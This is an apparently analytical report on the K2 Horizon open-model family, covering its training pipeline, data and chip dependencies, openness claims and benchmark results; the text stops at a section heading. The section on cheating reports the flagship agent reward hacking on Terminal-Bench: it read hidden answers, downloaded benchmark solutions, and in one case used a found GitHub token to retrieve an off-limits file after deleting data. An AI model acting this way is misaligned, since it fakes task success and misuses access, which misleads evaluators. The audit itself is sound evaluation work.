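When the K2 Team tested the 3.7B model 20,000 steps into mid-training, its score had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, and the training error had shown no matching jump. The flagship had similar brief drops in the last stage of mid-training. Researchers could use the checkpoints to find out whether the model had really lost these abilities for a time or had only started to give its answers in a form the tests did not recognise.

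The release also allows unusually well-controlled comparisons between sizes. Two pairs of models, the 3.7B with the 36B-A4B and the 7B with the 32B, received identical batches of text within each pair at every step. If an ability appears earlier in the 32B than in the 7B, differences in the pre-training text cannot explain it. Comparing the 32B with the 36B-A4B shows how a dense model differs from a mixture of experts of similar total size, although those two received the same corpus in different orders.

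The team did not run its main tests during the first phase of the flagship's pre-training, and it used different methods to test the second phase and mid-training, so their scores are not directly comparable. An outside group could use the checkpoints and IFM's testing program to measure the whole run with one method.

Researchers can also change one training stage and keep the rest. Repeating only mid-training, starting from the 3.7B's last pre-training checkpoint, would take about 30,000 H200-hours by the same rule, a twelfth of the compute needed to train the model from the start. They could, for example, leave out all the agent trajectories and see which abilities disappear. This experiment isn't possible with a closed model or one released only as finished weights.

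Training can continue from a checkpoint's weights alone. IFM began the flagship's second phase this way, discarding the optimiser state, which is the running record the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter. It raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps to let the model settle. Outsiders can do the same, though they would not reproduce IFM's run exactly.

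### How other open developers compare

K2 Horizon is probably "fully open" by a common standard, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. That definition accepts a good description of the data in place of the data itself, and the K2 Team describes its sources and processing at length. The release does not fully meet LLM360's stricter definition, which IFM chose, because IFM has held back some data and some checkpoints.

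The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, comes closer to LLM360's ideal with its Olmo models. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with code, intermediate checkpoints, and the data for pre-training, mid-training and post-training, so outsiders can download the later-stage data that IFM asks people to regenerate. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the flagship's total.

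Apertus is a closer parallel to the UAE's project, because public institutions in a small, wealthy country made it. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it only on openly available data, and published checkpoints, training code and the scripts that prepare the data. Apertus covers more than a thousand languages, and outsiders can rebuild its multilingual text from public sources, which they cannot do for K2 Horizon's Arabic text.

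NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 is the most serious challenge to IFM's claims. NVIDIA's policy is to release the family's weights, training recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. IFM benefited directly, since 18 of the 30 public data sets that the K2 Team converted for mid- and post-training carry the Nemotron name. NVIDIA thus publishes finished data for stages where IFM mainly offers pipelines. IFM offers more checkpoints from the training run, whereas NVIDIA has generally released base and finished models without a long series of them.

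### Whether it is the largest fully open release

MBZUAI's claim that K2 Horizon is "the largest fully open model release in AI history" depends on whether Nemotron 3 counts as fully open. The flagship is more than five times the size of the largest Apertus model and more than ten times the size of the largest Olmo 3 model. But IFM's page for the flagship lists Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion parameters, while all six K2 Horizon models together have about 467 billion.

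IFM could exclude Nemotron 3 Ultra by requiring checkpoints from throughout training, as LLM360 does. But MBZUAI defined full openness more loosely in its announcement, as publishing weights, code, training data and methodology. NVIDIA has a strong case for the title under that definition, since both developers publish these things and both hold back some data. If all training data must be available, neither model qualifies.

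The claim was also wrong about the flagship when MBZUAI made it, because that model's data, training code and intermediate checkpoints were not yet public. Since November, IFM has been able to defend a narrower claim, that K2 Horizon includes the largest model any developer has released with checkpoints from every stage of its training and most of its pre-training data.

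## How the models were trained, and whose chips and models they depend on

IFM pre-trained K2 Horizon from scratch, unlike the first K2 Think, which was built on Alibaba's weights. But IFM needed outside suppliers at every stage. American companies provided the chips and much of the text, and IFM used American and Chinese models to write or grade training examples. How much this limits the UAE depends on what each supplier contributed, which is clearest for the flagship because it went through every stage of training.

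### Choosing the mix of text

IFM had to decide how much of the pre-training text should be web pages, code, mathematics and other material. Developers usually train small models on several mixes and choose the mix whose model scores best. The K2 Team concluded that this method would have led it to choose the wrong mix.

The team compared three mixes drawn from the same sources. It scored them by the average result on 13 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code:

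| | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Instructions and answers | 4.1% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Predicted score at 7 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| Predicted score at 31.2 billion parameters | 57.4 | 56.7 | 55.1 |

In real training runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix scored highest, at 40.5, and the web-heavy mix lowest, at 36.6. The team suspected that small models learn quickly from exam-like material but soon stop benefiting from it, while larger models can learn more from the variety of text on the web. It therefore predicted the scores of larger models in two steps.

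The team first measured how well small models trained on each data mix predicted several kinds of text they had not seen. It fitted curves relating the prediction errors to model size and training length, then extended the curves to models of up to 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The team used a separate set of models to work out how the errors on each kind of text related to test scores, and applied that relationship to the extended curves to predict the larger models' scores.

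The ranking reversed at every predicted size. At 31.2 billion parameters, the web-heavy mix was predicted to do better than the maths-heavy mix on 11 of the 13 tests and worse on only two, both in mathematics. IFM based its final mixes on the web-heavy one.

The reversal is plausible but unconfirmed, because the team did not train large models on the rejected mixes. Its predictions are for models about 20 times larger than the largest used to fit the curves, and for training runs 340 times longer than the longest one. They are also for dense models, but the flagship is a mixture of experts. The choice of mix may not have mattered much, since only 2.3 points separate the best and worst mixes at the largest size. The team credits its largest gains to new and varied data.

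### Pre-training in two phases

IFM trained the flagship on 7.05 trillion tokens in the first phase and 8.05 trillion in the second. In the second phase, it raised the share of web text and replaced some ordinary source code with worked solutions to programming tasks.

The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. The team gave larger models a lower rate, following the rule

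$$\eta \propto N^{-1/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of active parameters. A model with four times as many active parameters therefore gets about half the learning rate.

Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training so that the parameters settle. IFM instead kept the flagship's rate at its peak and averaged the parameters of four late checkpoints, which has a similar effect. The team suspects that the high rate is why the training error kept jumping suddenly late into the run. During the first phase, engineers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint about 14 times per 100,000 steps, compared with at most 1.2 times for four of the smaller models.

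### Ten trillion tokens of synthetic text

IFM's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. The categories that consist mostly of such text made up about 45% of the web-heavy mix. At that share, the flagship would have been trained on nearly 7 trillion tokens of it, not counting the synthetic text in NVIDIA's web data.

For mathematics, the team reused the problems it had collected for K2-V2, with solutions from the same two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The team found the style of model reasoning unnatural and too uniform, so it had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite Qwen's solutions as study guides, debates, interviews and lessons. The problems were less varied because a program had generated more than 80% of them from templates. Questions about prime numbers made up only 4% of the problems but led to most of the answers that exceeded the length limit.

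The team had no comparable collection of programming problems, so it had GPT-OSS-120B write one. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms or data structures with a piece of real Python code and random settings for difficulty, subject and style. The model wrote 259 million tasks and then solved many of them. The team removed the good-luck wishes that ended 73% of the tasks.

The largest set, 3.18 trillion tokens, began with about 6 million questions. A search program found eight relevant documents for each question, and GPT-OSS-120B used them to write a text of a chosen type, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or a piece of counterfactual reasoning.

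IFM did not check most of this material for correctness. The team argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. Keeping such solutions works best when the errors are scattered, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote about three-quarters of the synthetic text, so a mistake it makes consistently could appear many times.

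The team tested the data for repetition by compressing it, since repetitive text compresses more. The reasoning texts in the largest set compressed to nearly the same degree as natural web pages and code. This is good evidence that their wording varies, but it can't show whether they share factual errors.

### Mid-training

Mid-training used about 1.09 trillion tokens at a context length of 32,000, another 0.50 trillion at 128,000 and 0.32 trillion at 512,000. IFM included records of agents at work from the start of mid-training, whereas many developers add them only in post-training.

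Some of the coding data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. Pull requests contain a programmer's code but not the reasoning behind it, so the team used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to write the reasoning for millions of them. The team also ran the same model as a coding agent on tasks taken from pull requests, which produced 2.3 million sessions.

Qwen3.5 also generated questions and answers about long documents, using only a few short passages from each. The team then put the full document into the training example, so K2 Horizon had to find the answer in a text of up to 512,000 tokens, a harder task than the teacher's.

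After the first mid-training runs, the model often called tools that did not exist, because the data included undefined tools. In another set of examples, the project was always in a folder called "/workspace". The model then looked for that folder even when the project was somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40%. IFM corrected both problems, but the second only in the last stage of mid-training.

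### Five specialists merged into one model

IFM next made five copies of the flagship and improved each in one area through reinforcement learning. A specialist attempted the same task several times, from 8 attempts for instruction following to 128 for tool use. Each attempt received a reward $r_i$, which the training program converted into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

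Here $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts succeed and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the program discards the group because no attempt did better than another.

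The specialist in knowledge work gained 21 points on the score it was trained to raise, but about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties for faulty tool calls. It also learned to solve more tasks, as the share that it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%.

Training the specialists separately let different teams work on different clusters and kept problems in one area from spreading to another. IFM then had to combine five sets of weights. For most parameters, it used the rule

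$$W_j = W_{0,j} + \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i \in A_j}\left(W_{i,j} - W_{0,j}\right)$$

where $W_{0,j}$ is parameter $j$ before reinforcement learning, $W_{i,j}$ is its value in specialist $i$, and $A_j$ is the set of specialists that changed it noticeably. If only one specialist raised a parameter by 0.01, the merged model keeps the full increase. A plain average over all five would have cut it to 0.002. If no specialist changed a parameter, it keeps its old value.

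All five specialists change the parts of the model that process every token, so IFM used a second method to merge these parts. This method treats each table of parameters as a set of directions and strengths. It combines the specialists' changes to the directions and keeps the original strengths.

The K2 Team tested the model before reinforcement learning, the relevant specialist and the merged model:

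| Area | Test | Before | Specialist | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Tool use | τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Knowledge work | GDPval | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Not answering wrongly | Omniscience | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

The merged model lost part of the gain in banking but matched or beat the specialists elsewhere. It also improved from 37.8% to 46.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal for which IFM had trained no specialist.

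### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Final fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. Two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote and carried out most of the tasks. IFM used both correct and incorrect demonstrations for the first 280 billion tokens and only correct ones for the rest.

The flagship's Terminal-Bench score rose from 46.1% to 70.2% during this stage, so about three-quarters of its gain since mid-training came after IFM began training it on these demonstrations.

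Part of the gain came from better habits in using the terminal. After the merge, the model got stuck in loops in 11.6% of attempts, sending one interrupt command after another when the terminal stopped responding. After the first phase of fine-tuning, this happened in fewer than 1% of attempts. In the demonstrations from this kind of terminal, the agent usually waited when the screen had not changed, and K2 Horizon learned to do the same. It also learned the exact format in which the test expects commands. Another capable model could probably have taught these habits, so the score does not show that IFM needed Kimi or DeepSeek in particular.

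### Mixture-of-Value Attention

The 36B-A4B skipped reinforcement learning and went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning. It is the only K2 Horizon model with Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA), which IFM designed.

In ordinary attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The value is the information that one token passes to another. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to measure how relevant each one is, then adds up their values, weighted by relevance. It uses the same table of parameters, $W_v$, to compute every token's value, so that $v = xW_v$, where $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token.

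MoVA replaces that table with 64 and uses four of them for each token:

$$V(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}(x)} p_i(x)\,\phi\!\left(xW_v^{(i)}\right)$$

A router selects the four tables in the set $\mathcal{V}(x)$ and gives each a weight $p_i(x)$. The model applies the nonlinear function $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ to each result before adding them together. Without this step, the four tables would act like one blended table, and having several would help much less.

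The published dimensions imply that these tables hold about 7.5 billion parameters, a fifth of the model, but the model uses only about 0.5 billion of them for any one token. It stores only the combined value for each token, so MoVA does not increase the memory it needs for a long text.

The K2 Team compared the 36B-A4B with the dense 32B, which was trained on the same text but uses about seven times as many parameters per token. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 36B* includes the token tables in its count and lists 5.95 billion parameters per token for the 36B-A4B. Counted that way, the ratio is closer to six. After pre-training, the 36B-A4B trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four tests. The finished model was 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench and 2.7 ahead on τ³-Banking.

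These are good results for a model that takes much less compute to run, but they don't show how much MoVA contributed. The 36B-A4B also has ordinary experts and a new gate that controls the output of attention, and IFM used a higher learning rate for it than for the 32B. To isolate MoVA's effect, IFM would need to train the same model with ordinary attention, but it reports no such test.

### Where the data came from

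The table totals the team's figures for the main foreign data sources. They measure how much text IFM prepared, not how much the flagship was trained on.

| Source | Supplier | Contribution | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron data sets | NVIDIA, US | Web text, code, mathematics and instructions | 7.5 trillion |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI, US | Most of the synthetic pre-training text | 7.4 trillion |
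| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI, US | Long programming solutions for mid-training | 0.54 trillion |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba, China | Solutions to mathematical problems | 0.80 trillion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba, China | Coding sessions, developers' reasoning and questions about documents | 0.46 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 | Moonshot, China | Office tasks, web browsing and simulated research | 0.05 trillion |
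| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek, China | Office tasks and long coding sessions | 0.01 trillion |

The Qwen3.5 figure includes a lot of human writing, because the model only added reasoning or a question to many existing files and documents. Qwen3-32B had more influence than its row shows, since GPT-OSS-120B produced about 2 trillion tokens by rewriting Qwen3-32B's solutions. The Kimi and DeepSeek rows cover only the datasets for which the team gives separate figures, so they understate how much of the 330 billion fine-tuning tokens came from those two suppliers.

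About three-quarters of the web text that IFM took from NVIDIA is synthetic. Other models rephrased or translated web pages, or wrote questions and answers about them.

The teacher models also left traces in the data. Many examples referred to an instruction about "oververbosity" that nobody had given, and some models called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. IFM wrote a program to reject such examples. IFM also removed text generated by Meta's Llama models and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from some of NVIDIA's data, probably because both are released under their makers' own licences.

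Using these teacher models weakens IFM's transparency. In its December 2025 post on *K2-V2*, IFM complained that developers could not reproduce or audit the popular open-weight models, almost all of which came from China. The text that Qwen and GPT-OSS generated for K2 Horizon is public, but nobody outside Alibaba and OpenAI can trace a mistake in it back to those models' training data.

IFM also took the basic dimensions of its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and both of its mixture-of-experts models follow a design that DeepSeek published. This creates little continuing dependence on either company, because IFM can reuse a published design without its inventor's help.

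### The chips and the cluster

IFM trained all six models on servers with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and two Intel processors each, the same configuration it had used for *K2-V2*. It backed up checkpoints to Amazon's cloud, which also ran the isolated computers that agents used during reinforcement learning.

The K2 Team doesn't say where the cluster is or how many chips it has, but the training settings allow a rough estimate for the flagship. In the stages with the longest context, each batch held 64 sequences and the team spread each sequence over 32 chips, so at most 2,048 chips could work on the model at once. Fine-tuning lasted 8.6 days, and finishing in that time would have taken at least 160 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. The real number was probably well above that minimum, since long sequences need extra computation.

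The best clue to the location comes from Core42, the cloud company of the Abu Dhabi group G42. In a customer story published two weeks before the launch, Core42 (2026) wrote that MBZUAI trained "frontier models like Jais and K2" on Core42's cloud, which it called sovereign. It added that such models need thousands of chips. The story was an advertisement for Core42's service and named neither K2 Horizon nor a data centre. A UAE company therefore probably provided the computing, but it is unclear whether the machines were in the UAE.

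If the H200s are in the UAE, they probably needed an American export licence. If they are elsewhere, the host country can regulate the cluster or cut off IFM's access to it.

### How sovereign K2 Horizon is

IFM called K2 Think V2, the model before K2 Horizon, its "first fully sovereign reasoning model". Whether K2 Horizon is also fully sovereign depends on whether sovereignty means being free to run a model, able to retrain it, or independent of foreign suppliers.

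A UAE ministry or company can install K2 Horizon on its own machines, and no foreign supplier can change the models or end the service. Every other country can do the same, and the UAE already could with the first K2 Think. Users still have to pay for the hardware. The flagship needs eight H200s, while IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* gives tested settings for running the 36B model on two.

A larger gain is that IFM can retrain the models, which it first became able to do when it replaced Alibaba's base model with K2-V2. For K2 Horizon, it has the complete training data, including the parts it withheld from the public, as well as the code and the people who ran the training. It has also saved the synthetic text, so it could repeat pre-training without generating more text with the teacher models, though it would still need access to a large cluster.

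Even with K2 Horizon, the UAE depends on foreign suppliers. IFM had no domestic replacement for NVIDIA's chips, and it relied on American and Chinese models for trillions of tokens of training text.

Defenders of IFM's approach can reply that its teachers are all open-weight models, so IFM could keep using the copies it has downloaded even if OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing models. The team ran Kimi K2.6 on its own cluster, for example, without depending on Moonshot's service. IFM is also safer with suppliers in two rival countries than in one.

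This reply is convincing for K2 Horizon but weaker for its successors. The K2 Team says that a strong teacher model is essential and that switching to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which were new at the time, improved the flagship. If IFM could use only old teachers while its competitors had better ones, it would probably fall behind on agentic tasks.

IFM has begun to reduce this dependence. Reinforcement learning can improve a model without demonstrations, although IFM used GPT-OSS-120B to grade some of the scientific answers. The team also built an adviser, a second model that is given the correct solution to a programming or science task but is not allowed to reveal it. The adviser warns the first model when it is about to submit a flawed answer. On 168,990 tasks, this raised the share with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%, giving IFM correct examples for many tasks that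 the first model had failed without the adviser. IFM could also use the flagship as a teacher for the next generation, though it does not report trying this.

Chips are a harder problem than models because IFM can copy a model but cannot copy NVIDIA's H200 chips. The machines it already uses will keep working if deliveries stop, so the UAE would not lose K2 Horizon or the ability to retrain it. But a much larger successor would need more chips or newer ones, and the American government can refuse to let NVIDIA sell them. Nanos, Nishball and Patel reported in *Core42/G42* that NVIDIA resumed deliveries to the UAE only after an export licence came through.

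## How well the models perform

K2 Horizon's flagship is strongest at agentic work, which IFM trained it for most heavily. In IFM's tests, it ranks near the top of a small group of open-weight models. In independent tests, it ranks behind several Chinese open-weight models that IFM left out of its main comparison, and well behind the best closed models.

### The flagship in IFM's own tests

The K2 Team compared the flagship with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, MiniMax M3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The scores are percentages, except on GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess.

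| Test | What the model has to do | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | Complete long jobs with software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Answer questions about a whole code repository | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | – | 25.5 |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional work | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,162 | 1,234 |
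| τ³-Banking | Handle bank customers' requests | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| AutomationBench | Automate office workflows | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Apex-Agents | Carry out long professional assignments | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| MCPMark | Use outside services through a standard protocol | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 44.4 | 77.1 |
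| WildClawBench | Do open-ended everyday tasks | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 34.2 | 52.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a computer terminal | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Change real software projects | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many fields | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 |
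| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The flagship came first or second on eight of the 12 agentic and coding tests, although it has the fewest total parameters of the five models. Expert science is its main weakness. It trailed GLM-5.2 by nine points on Humanity's Last Exam and solved fewer than half as many CritPt problems.

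Some of the differences are small. The flagship's lead of 5.4 points over GLM-5.2 on Toolathlon-Verified amounts to about six of the 108 tasks, averaged over three runs. IFM ran MCPMark and Apex-Agents only once. For BrowseComp, it took the rivals' scores from their makers' reports, which used different set-ups. For the other tests, it used Artificial Analysis's scores for the rivals where they existed and ran the remaining tests itself. IFM cut off the agent's internet access for SWE-Atlas-QnA and SWE-bench Pro so the model could not look up the answers.

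The flagship is unusually good at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 23% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was about 25%, less than half K2 Think V2's 52%. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 23 right and 20 wrong, and decline 57. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would get about 43 right but 53 wrong.

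The K2 Team wrote that the flagship "approaches closed frontier models on agentic tasks". It based this on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored between 64.8 and 71.6 on Toolathlon-Verified. OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models at the time. The team did run one of these, Claude Fable 5, on Terminal-Bench, where it passed 80.4% of attempts and needed fewer than half as many turns as K2 Horizon, which took about 25 per attempt.

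### The rivals IFM left out

IFM's main comparison omits Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main teacher models for the flagship's fine-tuning, so readers cannot see how close the flagship came to them on these tests.

The K2 Team also left Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B out of the flagship's comparisons, comparing it only with the team's own 32B model. Across the two sets of results, Qwen3.8-27B beat the 375-billion-parameter flagship on six of the nine tests they share. It scored 79.8 to the flagship's 70.2 on Terminal-Bench, and 48.0 to 34.0 on τ³-Banking. The flagship did better on CritPt and on both measures of factual knowledge. Both models use a similar number of parameters for each token, but Qwen's total is about one-fourteenth of the flagship's, so it needs far less memory.

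The K2 Team did include newer rivals in MathErrataBench, its own test of how well models find mistakes in mathematics papers. Each model reviewed 200 papers with a total of 717 known problems, most of them identified from corrections researchers later made to their own papers.

| Model | Problems found |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% |
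| K2 Horizon flagship | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% |

K2 Horizon, which had no training for this task, came eighth of the 11 models tested. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead may be somewhat exaggerated. The test doesn't penalize false alarms, and Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the others reported between two and seven.

### Attempts that passed by cheating

Reward hacking is when an agent passes a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in a file it was not supposed to use. The K2 Team looked for it in the flagship's 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench, eight at each of 89 tasks. The agent passed 500 times, and the team asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge from the full record of each pass whether the solution was genuine.

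The judge flagged 24 passes, or 4.8%, on 10 of the tasks:

| What the agent did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's set-up files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public code | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in the supplied files | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

In one attempt, the agent had to recover a damaged database but accidentally deleted the file that contained the missing records. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched the site for the task's source. "Jackpot! I found the exact task and its official test," it wrote. It downloaded an encrypted copy of the lost file, decrypted it and used this off-limits copy to recover the records.

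Counting the 24 passes as failures lowers the flagship's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. That is still higher than the 65.2% scored by MiniMax M3, the next open-weight model in IFM's table. However, the K2 Team did not audit competing models' results, which might also fall. The team reported no such audit for the other tests.

### The smaller models

MBZUAI said that the three smallest models set a new state of the art for their sizes. IFM's results largely support this for the 7B and 3.7B models, especially on agentic tasks.

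| Test | K2 Horizon 7B | Best rival, 8–12B | K2 Horizon 3.7B | Best rival, 3–4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fix faults in software) | 72.4 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 77.8 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 61.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 72.7 | 73.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
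| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 77.1 |

The 7B led its group on seven of the 11 tests for which rivals had scores, and the 3.7B led on eight of 11. Their largest leads were in software repair and tool use, for which IFM had prepared millions of training examples. MBZUAI's claim that the 3.7B has the best reasoning of any model under 4 billion parameters is less well supported, since Qwen3.5-4B beat it by eight points on graduate-level science.

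MBZUAI's claim that the 0.9B is the best model of its size in mathematics, reasoning and tool use is too broad. The model led in mathematics, scoring 48.5% on the AIME 2026 competition against 40.4% for MiniCPM5-1B. But MiniCPM5-1B scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, and the 0.9B's 27.3% on GPQA Diamond is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

IFM launched the 32B before its training was complete. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, an IFM page on Hugging Face, lists a "Stage1" version that scored 36.6 on Terminal-Bench. The finished model scored 62.6 in November, still far behind Qwen3.8-27B's 79.8. That gap makes it hard to accept MBZUAI's description of the 32B as "among the most capable dense models for local hosting". The 36B-A4B is more impressive because it beat the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking while using about 4 billion parameters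 per token.

MindStudio, an outside software company, tested early versions of three model sizes that each fit on one graphics chip. All three struggled to write a program from scratch, and tool calls did not work properly through vLLM. The models handled major languages well but failed badly in less common ones. MindStudio ran only one round of informal tests on unfinished models, so the results are better evidence about the September release than about later versions.

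### Independent scores and the gap to the frontier

Artificial Analysis tested the flagship on launch day and gave it 47 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. This was 30 points above its predecessor, according to the company's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The predecessor was probably K2 Think V2 rather than the base model K2-V2, because Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2* lists K2-V2 at 14, which is 33 points below the flagship.

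The improvement was large, but other models already scored higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same version of the index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 57 for Kimi K3 and 51 for GLM-5.2, and noted that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 before June. On this measure, the flagship was more than three months behind the best closed models at launch. The real lag was probably longer, because the flagship had not yet reached 51.

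Artificial Analysis then made the index harder. It introduced version 4.2 the day after K2 Horizon's launch and version 4.3 three days later, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Version 4.3 dropped τ³-Banking, a test on which the flagship had done relatively well, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a newer edition. The company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the flagship a score of 31 after these changes, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models.

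K2 Horizon's drop from 47 to 31 on the newer tests does not mean that the model got worse. Claude Opus 5 also fell, to 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. But the gap between the two models grew from 16 points to 20, so the newer tests seem to suit K2 Horizon less well.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, in which most of the index depends on questions or answers that the public cannot see. It reported these scores:

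| Model | Index version 5 | Weights available in October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not yet |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | Yes |

No model with released weights scored above 32, so K2 Horizon, which is in that group, was at least 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 if Artificial Analysis had retested it. ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives the flagship an index score of 18 and ranks it 151st. If that score comes from version 5, the flagship was 40 points behind the leader. But ApX doesn't name the version, and the page is unreliable. It gives the wrong launch date and confuses K2 Horizon with Moonshot's Kimi K2.

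IFM's flagship is a capable open model, but it is not at the frontier. Stronger models were available to download in October, so the case for K2 Horizon depends more on its training data, checkpoints and unrestricted licence.

### Price and speed

In October, Artificial Analysis found one company offering the flagship over the internet, at a listed price of zero. The service produced 119 tokens per second, above the median of 75 for similar models, but users waited about 17 seconds for the first token, well over the median of about two.

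A provider that gives the service away could start charging at any time. Competing models are also cheap. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.6 Terra at its medium setting with a score of 30, almost the same as K2 Horizon's 31, at $0.18 per test task. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost even less, about $0.028 per task, in an Artificial Analysis chart described by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The chart showed it scoring 50 on an index similar to the one on which K2 Horizon scored 47.

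Organisations that run the flagship themselves pay for its eight H200s even when the chips are idle. At the same illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $24 an hour. Compression can reduce this cost, because storing most parameters in one byte instead of two shrinks the weights from 706 to 364 gibibytes, small enough for four H200s. The K2 Team found that the compressed model's accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the uncompressed model's on each of seven tests.

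Long texts slow the model down because it has to reread stored information about every earlier token. At its full context of 512,000 tokens, the flagship reads 122 gibibytes of this information for each new token, more than twice the amount of parameter data it reads.

### How Uno speeds up two of the models

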